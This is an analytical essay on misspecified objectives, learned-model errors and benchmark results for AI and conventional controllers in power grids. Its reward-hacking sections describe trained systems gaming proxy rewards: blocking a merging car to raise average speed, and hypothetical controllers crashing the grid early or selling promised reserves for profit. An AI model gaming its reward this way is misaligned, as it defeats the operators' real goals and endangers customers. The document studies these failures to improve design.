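Installation made a large difference to performance. The language model GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 out of 1 in OpenCode, a general agent program, but 0.44 in Aider, a program for editing code. Training cannot explain the gap because the model was the same, although each score comes from a single run. Some symptoms were also misleading. One agent itself produced a short-circuit current a thousand times too small, which looks like a unit error made during installation.

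### Solar inverters in the Blue Cut Fire

A real event is harder to classify than an invented one. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire in southern California spread towards major transmission lines and, at 11:45 am, caused a short circuit on a 500 kV line. Protection equipment cleared it in about 42 milliseconds. Solar plants across a wide area then stopped supplying 1,178 MW, although the short circuit had not cut off any of them. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traces the loss to the plants' inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels into alternating current. The inverters' logic follows fixed rules and is not AI, but it measures conditions, applies a specification and acts without human approval, so the event can be used to test whether the four categories work outside an invented example.

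NERC divides the loss into about 700 MW from inverters that miscalculated the grid's frequency, about 450 MW from inverters that stopped supplying current because the voltage was low, and about 100 MW without a known cause. These rounded figures add up to slightly more than the total.

The 700 MW loss came from a method of calculating frequency that was unsuited to a distorted voltage wave. The short circuit distorted the wave, and the inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz when the grid's real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. This could be mistaken for a malfunction, but when the manufacturers fed recordings of the disturbance into their inverters, one model again calculated a frequency far below the real one, so it was running as built. In an AI system, the unsuitable method would correspond to a learned-model error.

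The settings also contributed. These inverters disconnected within 10 milliseconds (0.6 of a cycle) of calculating a frequency of 57 Hz or less, which was too soon for the distortion to pass. Manufacturers had chosen an instant response because a table in NERC's standard listed "instantaneous trip" at that frequency. They thought the table required generators to disconnect, but it only permitted them to. Either a correct frequency reading or a longer delay would have kept the inverters connected. The agreed repair corrected the frequency settings by adding a delay of five seconds for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency.

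The 450 MW is a clearer case of misspecification. The voltage really had fallen below 90% of normal, and the inverters stopped feeding in current, as their settings required, then took about two minutes to return to full output. The grid therefore lost power just after a short circuit, even though the inverters worked as specified. Some plants' connection agreements expressly allowed them to stop feeding in current during a short circuit, so the specification suited the plants' owners. But it failed to express the goals of the organisations that run the grid, which are the goals that matter under the definition used here. The remaining 100 MW was lost when inverters disconnected because their protection detected too much direct current. The manufacturers did not yet know why this had happened, so nobody could assign the loss to a category.

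Another fire, the Canyon 2 Fire of October 2017, gave a rough test of the repairs. It caused two short circuits east of Los Angeles, and solar output fell by 682 MW after one and by 937 MW after the other. The *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), by NERC and WECC, the regional reliability body for western North America, found that no inverter had disconnected over a miscalculated frequency. Inverters still stopped feeding in current at low voltage, as their settings required. Many also disconnected during voltage spikes lasting less than a cycle, partly because their manufacturers had misread the standard's voltage limits as points where an inverter must disconnect. The first repair had left this misunderstanding in the voltage settings when it corrected the frequency settings.

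Some of these specifications are also expensive to change. At least one manufacturer told NERC that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification, or possibly replacement, to keep supplying current when voltage is low. Widespread losses of inverter output after ordinary short circuits continued for years, and NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* describes one in Utah in April 2023.

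### A backup repeats the wrong objective

The usual protection against a malfunction is a second copy. If the battery's scheduler has a 1% chance of being frozen at any moment, and an independent backup has the same chance, both will be frozen only 0.01% of the time. But if both copies use a penalty of $1,000, both will sell every time they face the conditions in the example. Adding a third copy and taking a majority vote would not help, because all three would make the same wrong decision.

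Better training doesn't help either. Even with an exact forecast of 5%, a $1,000 penalty gives an expected loss of only $50 per MWh, far below the $250 gain, so the system would still sell. More reliable hardware would only make it carry out the wrong sale more reliably. A backup with a separately trained model can help against learned-model errors if the two models don't make the same mistakes, but only a backup with a different objective or an additional limit can counter the misspecification.

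The maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 showed the problem in conventional software. The rocket had two units for measuring its position and movement, one of them a backup, with identical hardware and software. The backup would have been useful if the first unit had broken, but both shut down when a value exceeded the range their software could handle, and the rocket was lost. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* gives the Board's conclusion that "specification and design errors" in that software caused the loss of guidance information.

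In a power grid, the identical copies may be thousands of devices with the same settings, like the data-centre controls that switched to backup power together in 2024. After the Blue Cut Fire, engineers simulated a short circuit that lowered the voltage to below 90% of normal for about 7,200 MW of Californian solar generation. When all of that generation disconnected in the simulation, frequency across western North America fell to about 59.37 Hz, low enough to start automatic load shedding. NERC called this scenario highly unlikely, and in a separate study with other assumptions, frequency fell only to 59.62 Hz. If the inverters paused and then recovered within ten seconds, frequency stayed above the load-shedding level.

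### Is the boundary arbitrary?

Operators never write down all their limits, so after any accident someone can point to a limit that the specification should have included. By that reasoning, every failure would count as a misspecification.

*The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) rejects the Inquiry Board's conclusion that specification and design errors in the software caused the loss of the rocket. It traces the failure to an earlier stage, when engineers captured the requirements for the whole rocket. If Le Lann is right, the programmers could have followed their instructions perfectly and still lost the rocket, and rewriting the software from the same requirements would reproduce the problem. Both accounts rule out a chance breakdown, and on both an identical backup was useless. Misspecification can therefore still be told apart from malfunction in this case, even though the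 line between a requirement and a specification is unclear.

Misspecification is harder to tell from learned-model error. Suppose the battery's specification scores each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting an emergency as 1 and a quiet day as 0, so that lower scores are better. When the real risk is 5%, a model that always forecasts 5% scores 0.0475 on average, and a model that always forecasts 1% scores 0.0491. The scores differ by about 3%, but the battery would hold its energy under the first forecast and not under the second.

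If the specification accepts any average below 0.05, the model that forecasts 1% passes. Its error is then a misspecification, because the accuracy requirement doesn't protect the decision that depends on it. If the specification also requires forecasts to match the observed frequency of emergencies in high-risk conditions, the same model fails, and its error is a learned-model error. The label therefore depends on the written specification, as a breach of contract depends on the contract's terms, but it is not arbitrary. The label also affects the repair, since retraining against the loose requirement could easily produce another model with the same weakness.

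An operator can reduce later disputes by saving a dated version of the specification before the system goes into use and judging incidents against it. If that version omits a needed limit, it makes sense to call the omission a misspecification, because the limit has to be added to the document and to every other system built from it. The supplier may still prefer to say that its product met the specification, while the customer may say that it broke. Investigators can avoid much of that argument by reporting the results of tests that both sides can repeat, such as "the clean copy also sold" or "it held once we corrected the price".

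## Wrong objectives

In one version of the example, the battery scheduler sold its energy at the wrong moment because someone had set a single penalty too low. Dispatch programs and switching controllers depend on similar numbers. Whoever chooses these numbers has to turn the operator's priorities into one score, and that score may not reflect all of them.

### From goals to an objective function

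An objective function is the formula whose value an optimiser tries to make as low, or as high, as possible. A simple one for dispatch is

minimise Σ cᵢ × Pᵢ + Σ wₗ × sₗ

The first sum is the cost of generation, where Pᵢ is the output of power station i in MW and cᵢ is its cost per MWh. The second sum is the total penalty for overloads, where sₗ is the number of megawatts by which the flow on line l exceeds the line's limit and wₗ is the penalty per megawatt.

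Other requirements enter as constraints. The solution must always satisfy a hard constraint, such as a power station's maximum output. It can violate a soft constraint, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The penalty term makes each line's limit soft. Designers do this because, if every limit were hard, a fault could make it impossible to meet them all, and the program would return no answer when the operator most needed one.

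The formula leaves out the operator's order of priorities, which puts safety and supply ahead of cost. It adds penalties and operating costs together in dollars, so a large enough saving can outweigh the penalty for any overload. Safety and supply stay ahead of cost only if each penalty exceeds the highest possible cost of avoiding the violation.

Suppose a line is 20 MW over its limit. The operator can lower output at a cheap power station and raise it at one that costs $40 more per MWh, so moving 1 MW of generation costs $40 an hour. Because power divides among every available path, each megawatt moved takes only 0.5 MW off this line. One megawatt of relief therefore costs $80 an hour, and clearing the overload costs $1,600 an hour.

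With a penalty of $60 per MW, the overload adds only $1,200 to the score, so the optimiser leaves the line overloaded. With a penalty of $100 it would add $2,000, so the optimiser moves 40 MW of generation and relieves the line. In general, it relieves a line only if

d / r < w

where d is the difference in cost between the two power stations, r the share of each moved megawatt that comes off the line, and w the penalty. The software runs correctly at either penalty.

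The shape of a penalty matters as well as its size. This penalty is the same for 10 MW of overload lasting 20 hours as for 200 MW lasting one hour. On a line with a limit of 1,000 MW, the small overload produces about 2% more heat than the line does at its limit, and the large one 44% more. The small overload might do no damage, while the large one could make the conductor sag into a tree.

### The penalties in Texas

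ERCOT publishes the penalties in its dispatch program, which is conventional optimisation software. According to ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025), the program minimises the sum of the cost of generation, the cost of reserves and similar services, a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand, and penalties for breaking network limits. The table shows the highest cost the program will incur to take one megawatt off a line. The last two columns show the largest price difference between two power stations at which it will shift output from one to the other for this purpose, depending on how much of each shifted megawatt comes off the line.

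| Limit | Penalty per MW | Largest price difference if 2% comes off the line | Largest price difference if 50% comes off the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| In normal operation, or for voltage | $5,251 | $105 | $2,626 |
| After a contingency, above 200 kV | $4,500 | $90 | $2,250 |
| After a contingency, 100 to 200 kV | $3,500 | $70 | $1,750 |
| After a contingency, below 100 kV | $2,800 | $56 | $1,400 |

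In the line example, 50% of the shifted power comes off the line and the price difference is $40, so ERCOT's program would relieve the line at any voltage. The outcome is less certain when the only available power stations are far away and have little effect on the line. If 2% comes off the line and the price difference is $60, relief costs $3,000 per MW. At that cost, the program would protect a 138 kV line against a contingency but not a 69 kV line.

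ERCOT can't simply raise the penalties, because they also affect market prices. Suppose a power station charges $2,000 per MWh and each MW it generates takes only 0.02 MW off the overloaded line. The penalty would have to be $100,000 per MW for the station to be used. If the overload then persisted, that line alone could add $50,000 per MWh to the price at a location with a 50% effect on the line's flow. ERCOT concludes that no set of penalties can meet its reliability and efficiency goals while keeping every price within bounds in all circumstances.

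Staff take over once a penalty reaches its cap. They can switch lines, start more power stations, override the limits on individual generators or prepare to shed load. An automatic controller with the same penalties but no staff to intervene would be much less safe.

The penalties also depend on the program that uses them. For a 138 kV line after a contingency, the penalty is $3,500 in the real-time program but $900,000 in the day-ahead market program. ERCOT's rules require the day-ahead schedule to respect line limits, and the day-ahead program has to weigh the cost of starting power stations. Its penalties are also ranked so that it exceeds the limits on low-voltage lines before those on high-voltage lines.

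An important line can have a low penalty. ERCOT's *Change to maximum shadow prices for constraints previously determined as irresolvable* (2025) lists nine limits that the dispatch program consistently fails to satisfy, and four of them have a penalty of only $2,000 for 2026. This makes sense in a market because a higher penalty on a line that no power station can relieve would raise prices without reducing the overload. But if an engineer copied these penalties into a new controller to represent each line's importance, the controller would give some of the most troublesome lines the least protection.

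Individually reasonable penalties can also add up to a bad objective. When the loss of any of three elements would overload the same 138 kV line, the program can count that line three times, for a combined penalty of up to $10,500 per MW. A participant's data in ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2025) show one line counted under two contingencies at 6:55 on 19 February 2025, at about $3,051 and $3,500 per MW. At that moment, the price at one battery's location was $24,481 per MWh and the system-wide energy price was $495, but this line contributed little to the difference.

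In July 2026 an ERCOT committee forwarded a rule change under which staff should normally count only the contingency with the highest overload. The Lower Colorado River Authority, which proposed the change, argues in ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026) that the duplication from counting others as well costs customers money with "no perceived benefit". ERCOT's staff opposed making the rule mandatory, partly for reliability reasons. Another participant objected to removing any limit that the program can still satisfy.

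In a related dispute in California, a commenter in *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting*, published by the state's grid operator, CAISO, claims that the market program can award reserve contracts to power stations whose reserve is known to be undeliverable. The market monitor, in CAISO's *Comments on 3/24 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group*, wants the relevant settings kept as low as possible because no real-time results yet show that they improve delivery. If the commenter is right, the program is buying megawatts of reserve without ensuring that they can reach customers, which is what operators want.

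### When is a reward hackable?

Megawatts of reserve would then be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. In reinforcement learning, the proxy is the reward that designers write down, and the true reward would fully express what they want. Reward hacking raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one, as when the household robot hides clutter.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(a) is the total reward that policy a earns on average. Two reward functions, 1 and 2, are hackable if the available policies include some a and b for which

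J₁(a) < J₁(b) and J₂(a) > J₂(b)

In other words, switching from a to b improves one score and worsens the other. The overloaded line fits this definition. Suppose policy a relieves the line, policy b leaves it overloaded, and the reward is minus the hourly cost per megawatt of overload. Under the $60 penalty, a scores −80 and b scores −60. If the operator's true penalty is $100, a still scores −80 but b scores −100. Moving from a to b therefore improves the proxy score by 20 and makes the operator worse off by 20.

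A reward that leaves something out is not always hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

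The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time. It scores 0.6 on both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time, which scores 0.5 on the two-room proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The average reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. Random choice lets those frequencies vary smoothly, so some small change will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

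The theorem shows that a harmful improvement exists, but not that training will find it. Nearly every practical objective is hackable in this sense, even those that have worked well for decades, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. They also prove that any finite set of policies allows at least one useful proxy that is not hackable. An operator can therefore benefit from restricting what a system may do, through hard constraints or a safety filter, as well as from refining the reward.

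### Experiments with more capable systems

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often training finds such improvements. They used four simulations: highway traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. None modeled a power grid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained systems on each, and scored the results on the true reward.

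Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, as with the $60 penalty. Others replaced the goal with a different measure, such as average speed instead of average journey time. A grid controller would have this fault if its designers scored it on the number of overloaded lines and ignored how far each one exceeded its limit. One proxy measured traffic over too small an area. A utility might make a similar mistake by rewarding a controller for relieving the utility's own lines even when this pushed power onto a neighbour's.

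Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some simulations they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions and the accuracy of the observations. In five of the nine cases, more capable systems earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the networks reached a certain size.

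One of the sudden drops came from rewarding average speed on the highway. Smaller neural networks let a car merge from the on-ramp, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger ones stopped the car before it could merge. The cars already on the highway then drove faster, and there were enough of them to raise the average speed. But the average journey time also rose, because the cars on the ramp were stuck. Tests with smaller networks would not have predicted this.

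In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even in the systems that went wrong. So even if a measure has followed reliability closely for years, an operator can't assume it will keep doing so once a stronger optimiser starts to maximise it.

The other four proxies did no such harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, larger networks rewarded for surviving with little shooting flew better and scored more points, although some systems exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start. Whether the insulin case was a failure depends on whose goals count. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had taken the patient's costs as the true reward. A grid operator and a battery's owner could similarly disagree about whether a controller had failed.

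Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad systems without using the true reward. Their three detectors compared each system's choices with those of a smaller system that people had checked. A detector's score was how often it rated a bad system as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and each detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The best detector on the COVID-19 task scored 88% there but 57% on one of the traffic tasks. These percentages are rough because the tests covered only 74 systems in all.

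This work is now old, and its networks were tiny by current standards. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved. They conclude that foundation models, which are large models trained on internet-scale data, still exploit badly written goals and can do so more effectively. Their collection shows that the problem persists, but it doesn't show how common the problem is, because they picked the cases for being surprising.

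### Rewards for switching controllers

In 2019 RTE, the French transmission operator, began promoting competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which serve as a test bed for reinforcement learning on power grids. Competing software keeps a simulated grid running by changing how lines and other equipment connect at substations. This can relieve an overload without paying any power station to change its output.

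*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compares six rewards on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller searches ahead through possible switching actions, using a method adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero. Each test ran for 8,064 five-minute steps (28 days) unless the grid failed first. A controller that did nothing lasted 847 steps on average.

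The simplest reward gave 1 for each step the grid kept running and 0 for a failure or an illegal action. At their best, controllers trained on it averaged 7,937 steps, or 98.4% of the maximum. Another reward combined operating costs, overloads, distance from the normal layout and spare line capacity, with weights of 30, 200, 20 and 3. Its controllers reached only 4,484 steps. A reward for low energy losses led to 6,705 steps, but training was too slow to finish in the available time.

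Zetto and colleagues suggest that the more complex rewards created conflicting subgoals. A switching action that temporarily raises the load on some lines may prevent a later collapse, but a controller penalized for the extra load may never try it. However, the controllers were also tested on survival, and the search chose its actions by how long they kept the grid running, so the simple reward had a built-in advantage. The experiment shows that designers who want survival should reward it directly, but not that survival should be an operator's only goal.

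A controller earns the same survival reward whether every line is at 95% of its limit or at 50%. In the standard set-up, the controller looked for an action only when a line passed 98% of its limit. An operator following the N-1 rule would often have to act much earlier.

Rewards that do measure line loading can have odd exchange rates. The AlphaZero controller originally used the reward

R = exp(−u − 0.5 × n)

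where n is the number of disconnected lines. As long as no line is overloaded, u is the loading of the busiest line minus 0.5, or zero if that line is less than half full. One disconnected line therefore counts as much as raising the busiest line from 50% to 100% of its limit. A grid with all its lines connected and one at 95% scores 0.64, while a grid with one line disconnected and none above 50% scores 0.61. An operator might well prefer the second grid. This reward still did well in the comparison, at about 7,485 steps, so an odd exchange rate does not always lead to bad control.

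*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, lists a reward from 2020 that deducts 200 points if the grid fails. At each step, it also deducts 50 points times the fraction by which each line exceeds its limit. A line 20% over its limit therefore leads to a deduction of 10 points per step, which after 20 steps, or 100 minutes, adds up to the deduction for a blackout. This calculation omits a separate term for spare capacity, which changes the comparison.

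Such a reward could in principle make a blackout look attractive. Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, warn that if most steps earn a negative reward, a controller could learn to crash the grid early and stop the losses from adding up. They present this as a risk and did not measure it. Their own reward avoids it by staying between 0 and 1. It normally reduces to

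R = total consumption / total generation

so a grid that loses 2% of its energy in the wires earns 0.98 per step, and one that loses 1% earns 0.99. Keeping the grid running for one more step is worth about 100 times as much as that efficiency gain. The formula also gives the full reward whenever the marginal cost of electricity is zero, whatever the losses, so a controller has no reason to save energy at those times.

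The simulator's rules are also part of the objective. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues note that the simulator ends a run whenever any demand goes unserved, without considering the value of lost load. For a controller trained this way, disconnecting one village is as bad as blacking out the whole grid, so it could never learn to shed load in an emergency.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) instead bases separate rewards on line loading, departures from the grid's normal layout, and the wear and extra work that switching causes. The layout matters because networks withstand disturbances better when most of their lines stay connected. Separate rewards let an operator see what a controller gives up on the other goals to reduce an overload, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

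None of these results shows a switching controller that earned a high reward while running the grid badly by some other measure. Zetto and colleagues could look for one by rescoring their best controllers on how often the grid could have survived losing a line.

### Does profit conflict with reliability?

A controller that works for the owner of a battery or power station may have a much simpler objective, which is income. The argument that it will sacrifice reliability when the grid is under stress has four premises:

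1. The controller does whatever earns its owner the most.
2. Most of the cost of an outage falls on other people.
3. Breaking a promise to the grid pays best when power is scarce, because prices are highest then.
4. The penalty for breaking the promise is sometimes smaller than the gain.

If all four are true, the controller will sometimes break its promise just when the grid depends on it. Suppose a battery's owner has promised to keep 50 MWh in reserve, and the price rises to $5,000 per MWh. Selling the reserve earns $250,000. If the fine is $3,000 for each megawatt-hour that the battery fails to deliver, it comes to $150,000, and the controller sells. Even a fine of $6,000 may not be enough. If the operator calls on the reserve only half the time, and the owner pays only when caught short, the expected fine is also $150,000. To make the sale unprofitable, the fine has to exceed

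price / probability of paying it

which is $10,000 per MWh here.

The usual reply is that hard constraints and market penalties prevent this. The battery's software could refuse to discharge below 50 MWh, whatever the price. High prices also often reward what the grid needs. The $24,481 price in Texas meant that extra power at that location would relieve overloaded lines, so a battery programmed only to maximize income would have helped by discharging. On this view, profit and reliability conflict only where prices do not account for something, such as an emergency that might come an hour later.

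Both parts of the reply have gaps. A battery that can never discharge below 50 MWh can't deliver that energy in the emergencies that the reserve is meant for. The rule therefore needs an exception, but letting the controller decide when an emergency has begun would bring back the original problem. An instruction from the operator would be a safer trigger, as long as the communications link works. Market penalties have caps, and ERCOT accepts that no set of penalty values works in all circumstances. Prices also reflect only the limits that the dispatch program is set up to enforce.

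The argument is therefore sound in markets whose rules make its fourth premise true. An operator can check this before putting a controller into service by comparing the expected fine for breaking each promise with the most the controller could earn by breaking it at the market's highest allowed price. Experience with older software is a less reliable guide, because Pan and colleagues found that larger neural networks exploited gaps that smaller ones did not. None of the experiments described here tested a profit-seeking controller on a grid, so we don't know how often one would break its promises.

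## Wrong predictions and wrong reasoning

Even with the right penalty for lost supply, a battery scheduler will sell at the wrong time if its model estimates a 1% chance of an emergency when the true chance is 5%. Forecasting models tend to make such learned-model errors when conditions differ from their training data. Language models can also make them by producing a plan that reads well but is physically impossible on the network or violates one of its operating limits.

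### Averages hide the worst hours

Developers usually compare forecasting models by their average error. Suppose a year has 60 hours of extreme cold and 8,700 ordinary hours, and two models perform as follows.

| Model | Error in ordinary hours | Error in extreme cold | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5% | 10% | 1.56% |
| B | 1.7% | 3% | 1.71% |

Model A is more accurate on average. But if demand reaches 130,000 MW in cold weather, its forecast is 13,000 MW too low, while model B's is 3,900 MW too low. An operator with 5,000 MW in reserve could cover model B's error but not model A's.

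Many training methods square each error before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. Model A still scores slightly better, at 2.92 against 2.93, because extreme cold makes up less than 1% of the year. Training on this score would favour the model that is more likely to cause an outage.

A separate score for extreme hours would expose the problem, but it would be based on little data. The 60 hours might come from only two cold spells, and the errors within each spell probably have the same cause. A model could do well in both and still fail in a third that falls on a public holiday or brings stronger winds.

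### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it is used in. One kind occurs when inputs fall outside the range of the training data.

Suppose demand is 80,000 MW at 10°C and rises by 1,500 MW for each degree below that. Below −5°C, heat pumps can no longer keep houses warm by themselves and electric heating elements switch on, so demand rises by 2,500 MW per degree. At −15°C, demand is

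80,000 + 15 × 1,500 + 10 × 2,500 = 127,500 MW

If the training data stop at −5°C, a straight-line model continues the old trend and forecasts 117,500 MW, which is 10,000 MW too low. A random forest, which Stewart and colleagues list among the common machine-learning techniques in grid applications, does worse. A standard random forest averages the outcomes of similar past cases, so it can never forecast more than the highest demand in its training data. Here the highest demand is 102,500 MW, so the forecast falls 25,000 MW short.

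The other kind of shift changes the relationship between the inputs and demand. Stewart and colleagues note that a data centre's consumption depends on the computing work its users request, not on the usual forecasting variables such as weather and time of day. If 3,000 MW of data centres have opened since a model was trained, its forecasts may be 3,000 MW too low even on mild days. Staff can notice this error within days, whereas the cold-weather error doesn't appear until the weather turns cold.

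The remedies can conflict. Retraining on only the last two years of data would capture the new data centres but might leave out the last severe winter. Keeping older data would include that winter, but also a period when the same temperature produced less demand.

A utility with few records can start from a model trained elsewhere and adapt its final layers to local data. This method, called transfer learning, reduces the data and computing the utility needs. But if the local records contain no extreme cold, the adapted model still has no data on how local customers behave in such weather.

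### Winter Storm Elliott

In December 2022, temperatures fell rapidly across much of the eastern United States during Winter Storm Elliott. PJM had forecast a peak of about 127,000 MW for 23 December, but actual demand was more than 8,000 MW higher. The error left less reserve to cover equipment failures, though PJM did not have to disconnect customers.

Operators further south did shed load, by more than 5,000 MW in total. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, and NERC jointly investigated the storm and found that unplanned failures made about 90,000 MW of generation in the eastern grid unavailable at the worst point. Demand forecasts that were too low made the shortage worse, but the forecast errors were much smaller than the loss of generation.

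These figures are better evidence that rare conditions like Elliott are hard to forecast than that machine learning, or any other particular method, failed. Some of the forecasts may well have used neural networks, which have been common in demand forecasting for decades. But operators can combine trained models with weather forecasts, records of similar days and their own judgement, and it isn't possible to tell from the size of an error which of these was wrong.

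Investigators can separate some of the causes by rerunning a forecast with the temperatures that actually occurred. Suppose a model forecast 100,000 MW, demand reached 108,000 MW, and the rerun gives 105,000 MW. The weather forecast accounts for 5,000 MW of the error. The remaining 3,000 MW comes from the demand model or something missing from its inputs, such as the effect of the holiday.

### Simulated data and changing networks

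Real records contain few serious faults, so developers often train models on simulated ones. The simulation may be much tidier than a real grid. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, describe in detail how they created two years of hourly readings for 761 imaginary devices. For most types of device, they generated normal readings with

xₜ = b + 0.985 × (xₜ₋₁ − b) + ηₜ

where xₜ is the reading in hour t, b its usual value and ηₜ a small random change. Without further random changes, a departure from the usual value would halve in about 46 hours. The program keeps normal readings within a band on the safe side of the alarm limits. It then inserts about 34 faults per device, along with about 10 near-misses that come close to triggering an alarm.

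A fault detector trained on these readings could learn that any value outside the band marks an inserted event. On a real grid, a heatwave might push hundreds of healthy transformers outside their usual range at once, and the detector would flag them all. Wang and colleagues built the data to test language models and do not claim that it reproduces the physics of real equipment. But any model trained on simulated data can learn patterns that exist only in the simulator and not on the grid.

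Changes to the network cause a similar error. Suppose several lines connect two areas, and line A normally carries 40% of the power between them. A model trained under these conditions predicts 600 MW on line A when 1,500 MW flows between the areas. A crew then takes another line out for maintenance, which raises line A's share to 60%. With the same 1,500 MW flowing, line A now carries 900 MW, above its limit of 800 MW. If the model's inputs do not include which lines are in service, it still predicts 600 MW.

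Conventional power-flow software would recalculate the shares from its network model. It would make the same mistake only if someone had failed to record the missing line, which would be an implementation fault. The learned model can be wrong even when the records are up to date, because it was trained on the old network.

### Plans that read well

A language-model agent, which reads a request, calls software tools and writes a plan in ordinary language, can also produce a well-written plan that cannot work. For example, it might recommend discharging a battery at 25 MW for three hours to support the evening peak. That requires 75 MWh, so a battery holding 60 MWh would fall 15 MWh short.

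Trashchenkov's benchmark does not count the agent's explanation when scoring a plan. A plan that even slightly breaks any limit, such as a generator's maximum output or a battery's charge limits, scores zero. A plan that respects every limit but costs more than the best known solution gets partial credit. Exact calculations generally have to be accurate to within 0.1%.

The 41 kinds of task range from setting protection equipment to forecasting wind power. Trashchenkov gave each agent one published version of each task and one newly generated version that could not have been in its training data.

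| Agent | Language model | Published tasks | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Flash, free version | 0.951 | 0.973 |

Results on the new versions give no sign that the agents had memorised the published answers. But even Cursor's perfect score is compatible with a substantial error rate. If the 41 tasks were a random sample, an agent that fails 7% of similar tasks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them.

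Other models did worse. In OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.93, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 and Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 0.66. In Aider, the code-editing program, they scored 0.85, 0.51 and 0.53. These results matter to utilities whose security rules or budgets keep them from using the strongest cloud models. Typical errors included battery schedules that exceeded the available charge and a failure to report that part of a network had become isolated. One agent also gave the wrong verdict on whether equipment had met the rules for staying connected during a fault.

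A program can easily catch most of these errors because the task states the relevant limits and the network is small. About half of the benchmark's checks are exact for the problem as written. The rest use simplified models, and none of the checks runs a full power-system simulator. A plan could therefore pass a simplified check and still cause a voltage problem on a real network.

### Choosing which cases to calculate

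An agent that screens contingencies also has to decide which ones to calculate in full. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, tested this on a standard 39-bus network, where a bus is a point at which lines and other equipment connect. They considered the loss of any two of 46 branches, mostly lines and transformers, which gives

46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs

An agent could calculate the effects of only 80 of the 1,035 pairs and then had to report the 20 it considered most dangerous. A separate program calculated all the pairs and gave credit for each of the true worst 20 that the agent had both checked and reported. Mylonas and colleagues compared four language models with simple scripts that followed a fixed procedure, repeating the test with eight versions of demand and generation on the same network.

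| Method | Share of the worst 20 checked and reported |
|---|---|
| Script that starts with the most heavily loaded branches | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.300 |
| Script that combines three rankings | 0.225 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.081 |
| Random choice | 0.079 |
| Command-R 35B | 0.019 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.013 |

The best script found about ten of the worst 20 pairs, while GPT-5.5 found six. GPT-5.5 had the script's ranking as one of its tools, and could probably have matched the script by checking the top 80 pairs in that ranking. GPT-5.5's results varied widely between the eight versions, with a standard deviation of 0.214. This makes its average uncertain by about 0.08, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

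The other models failed in different ways. Qwen3.5 scored the same as a script that relied on a rough estimate of how flows would shift after each outage. Mistral-Nemo used only 28 of its 80 calculations on average. Command-R found some severe cases but submitted a report in only about one run in eight.

Finding one bad case was much easier than finding most of them. The worst pair that GPT-5.5 checked was on average 96% as severe as the true worst, compared with 93% for random choice. A single example of a dangerous outage is therefore weak evidence that an agent has searched well.

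Mylonas and colleagues call a conclusion "false-safe" when an agent treats a dangerous case as safe without a calculation to support it. They measure this as

false-safe rate = dangerous cases not both checked and reported / all dangerous cases

The false-safe rate is a useful measure for control rooms, where an omitted danger can matter more than an unnecessary warning. But the formula doesn't suit the test it was used in. The test counts the worst 5% of pairs, 52 in all, as dangerous, but a report can hold only 20, so even a perfect report would omit 32 and have a false-safe rate of 62%. An operator using this measure should allow the agent to report every dangerous case, and require a list of the cases it did not calculate.

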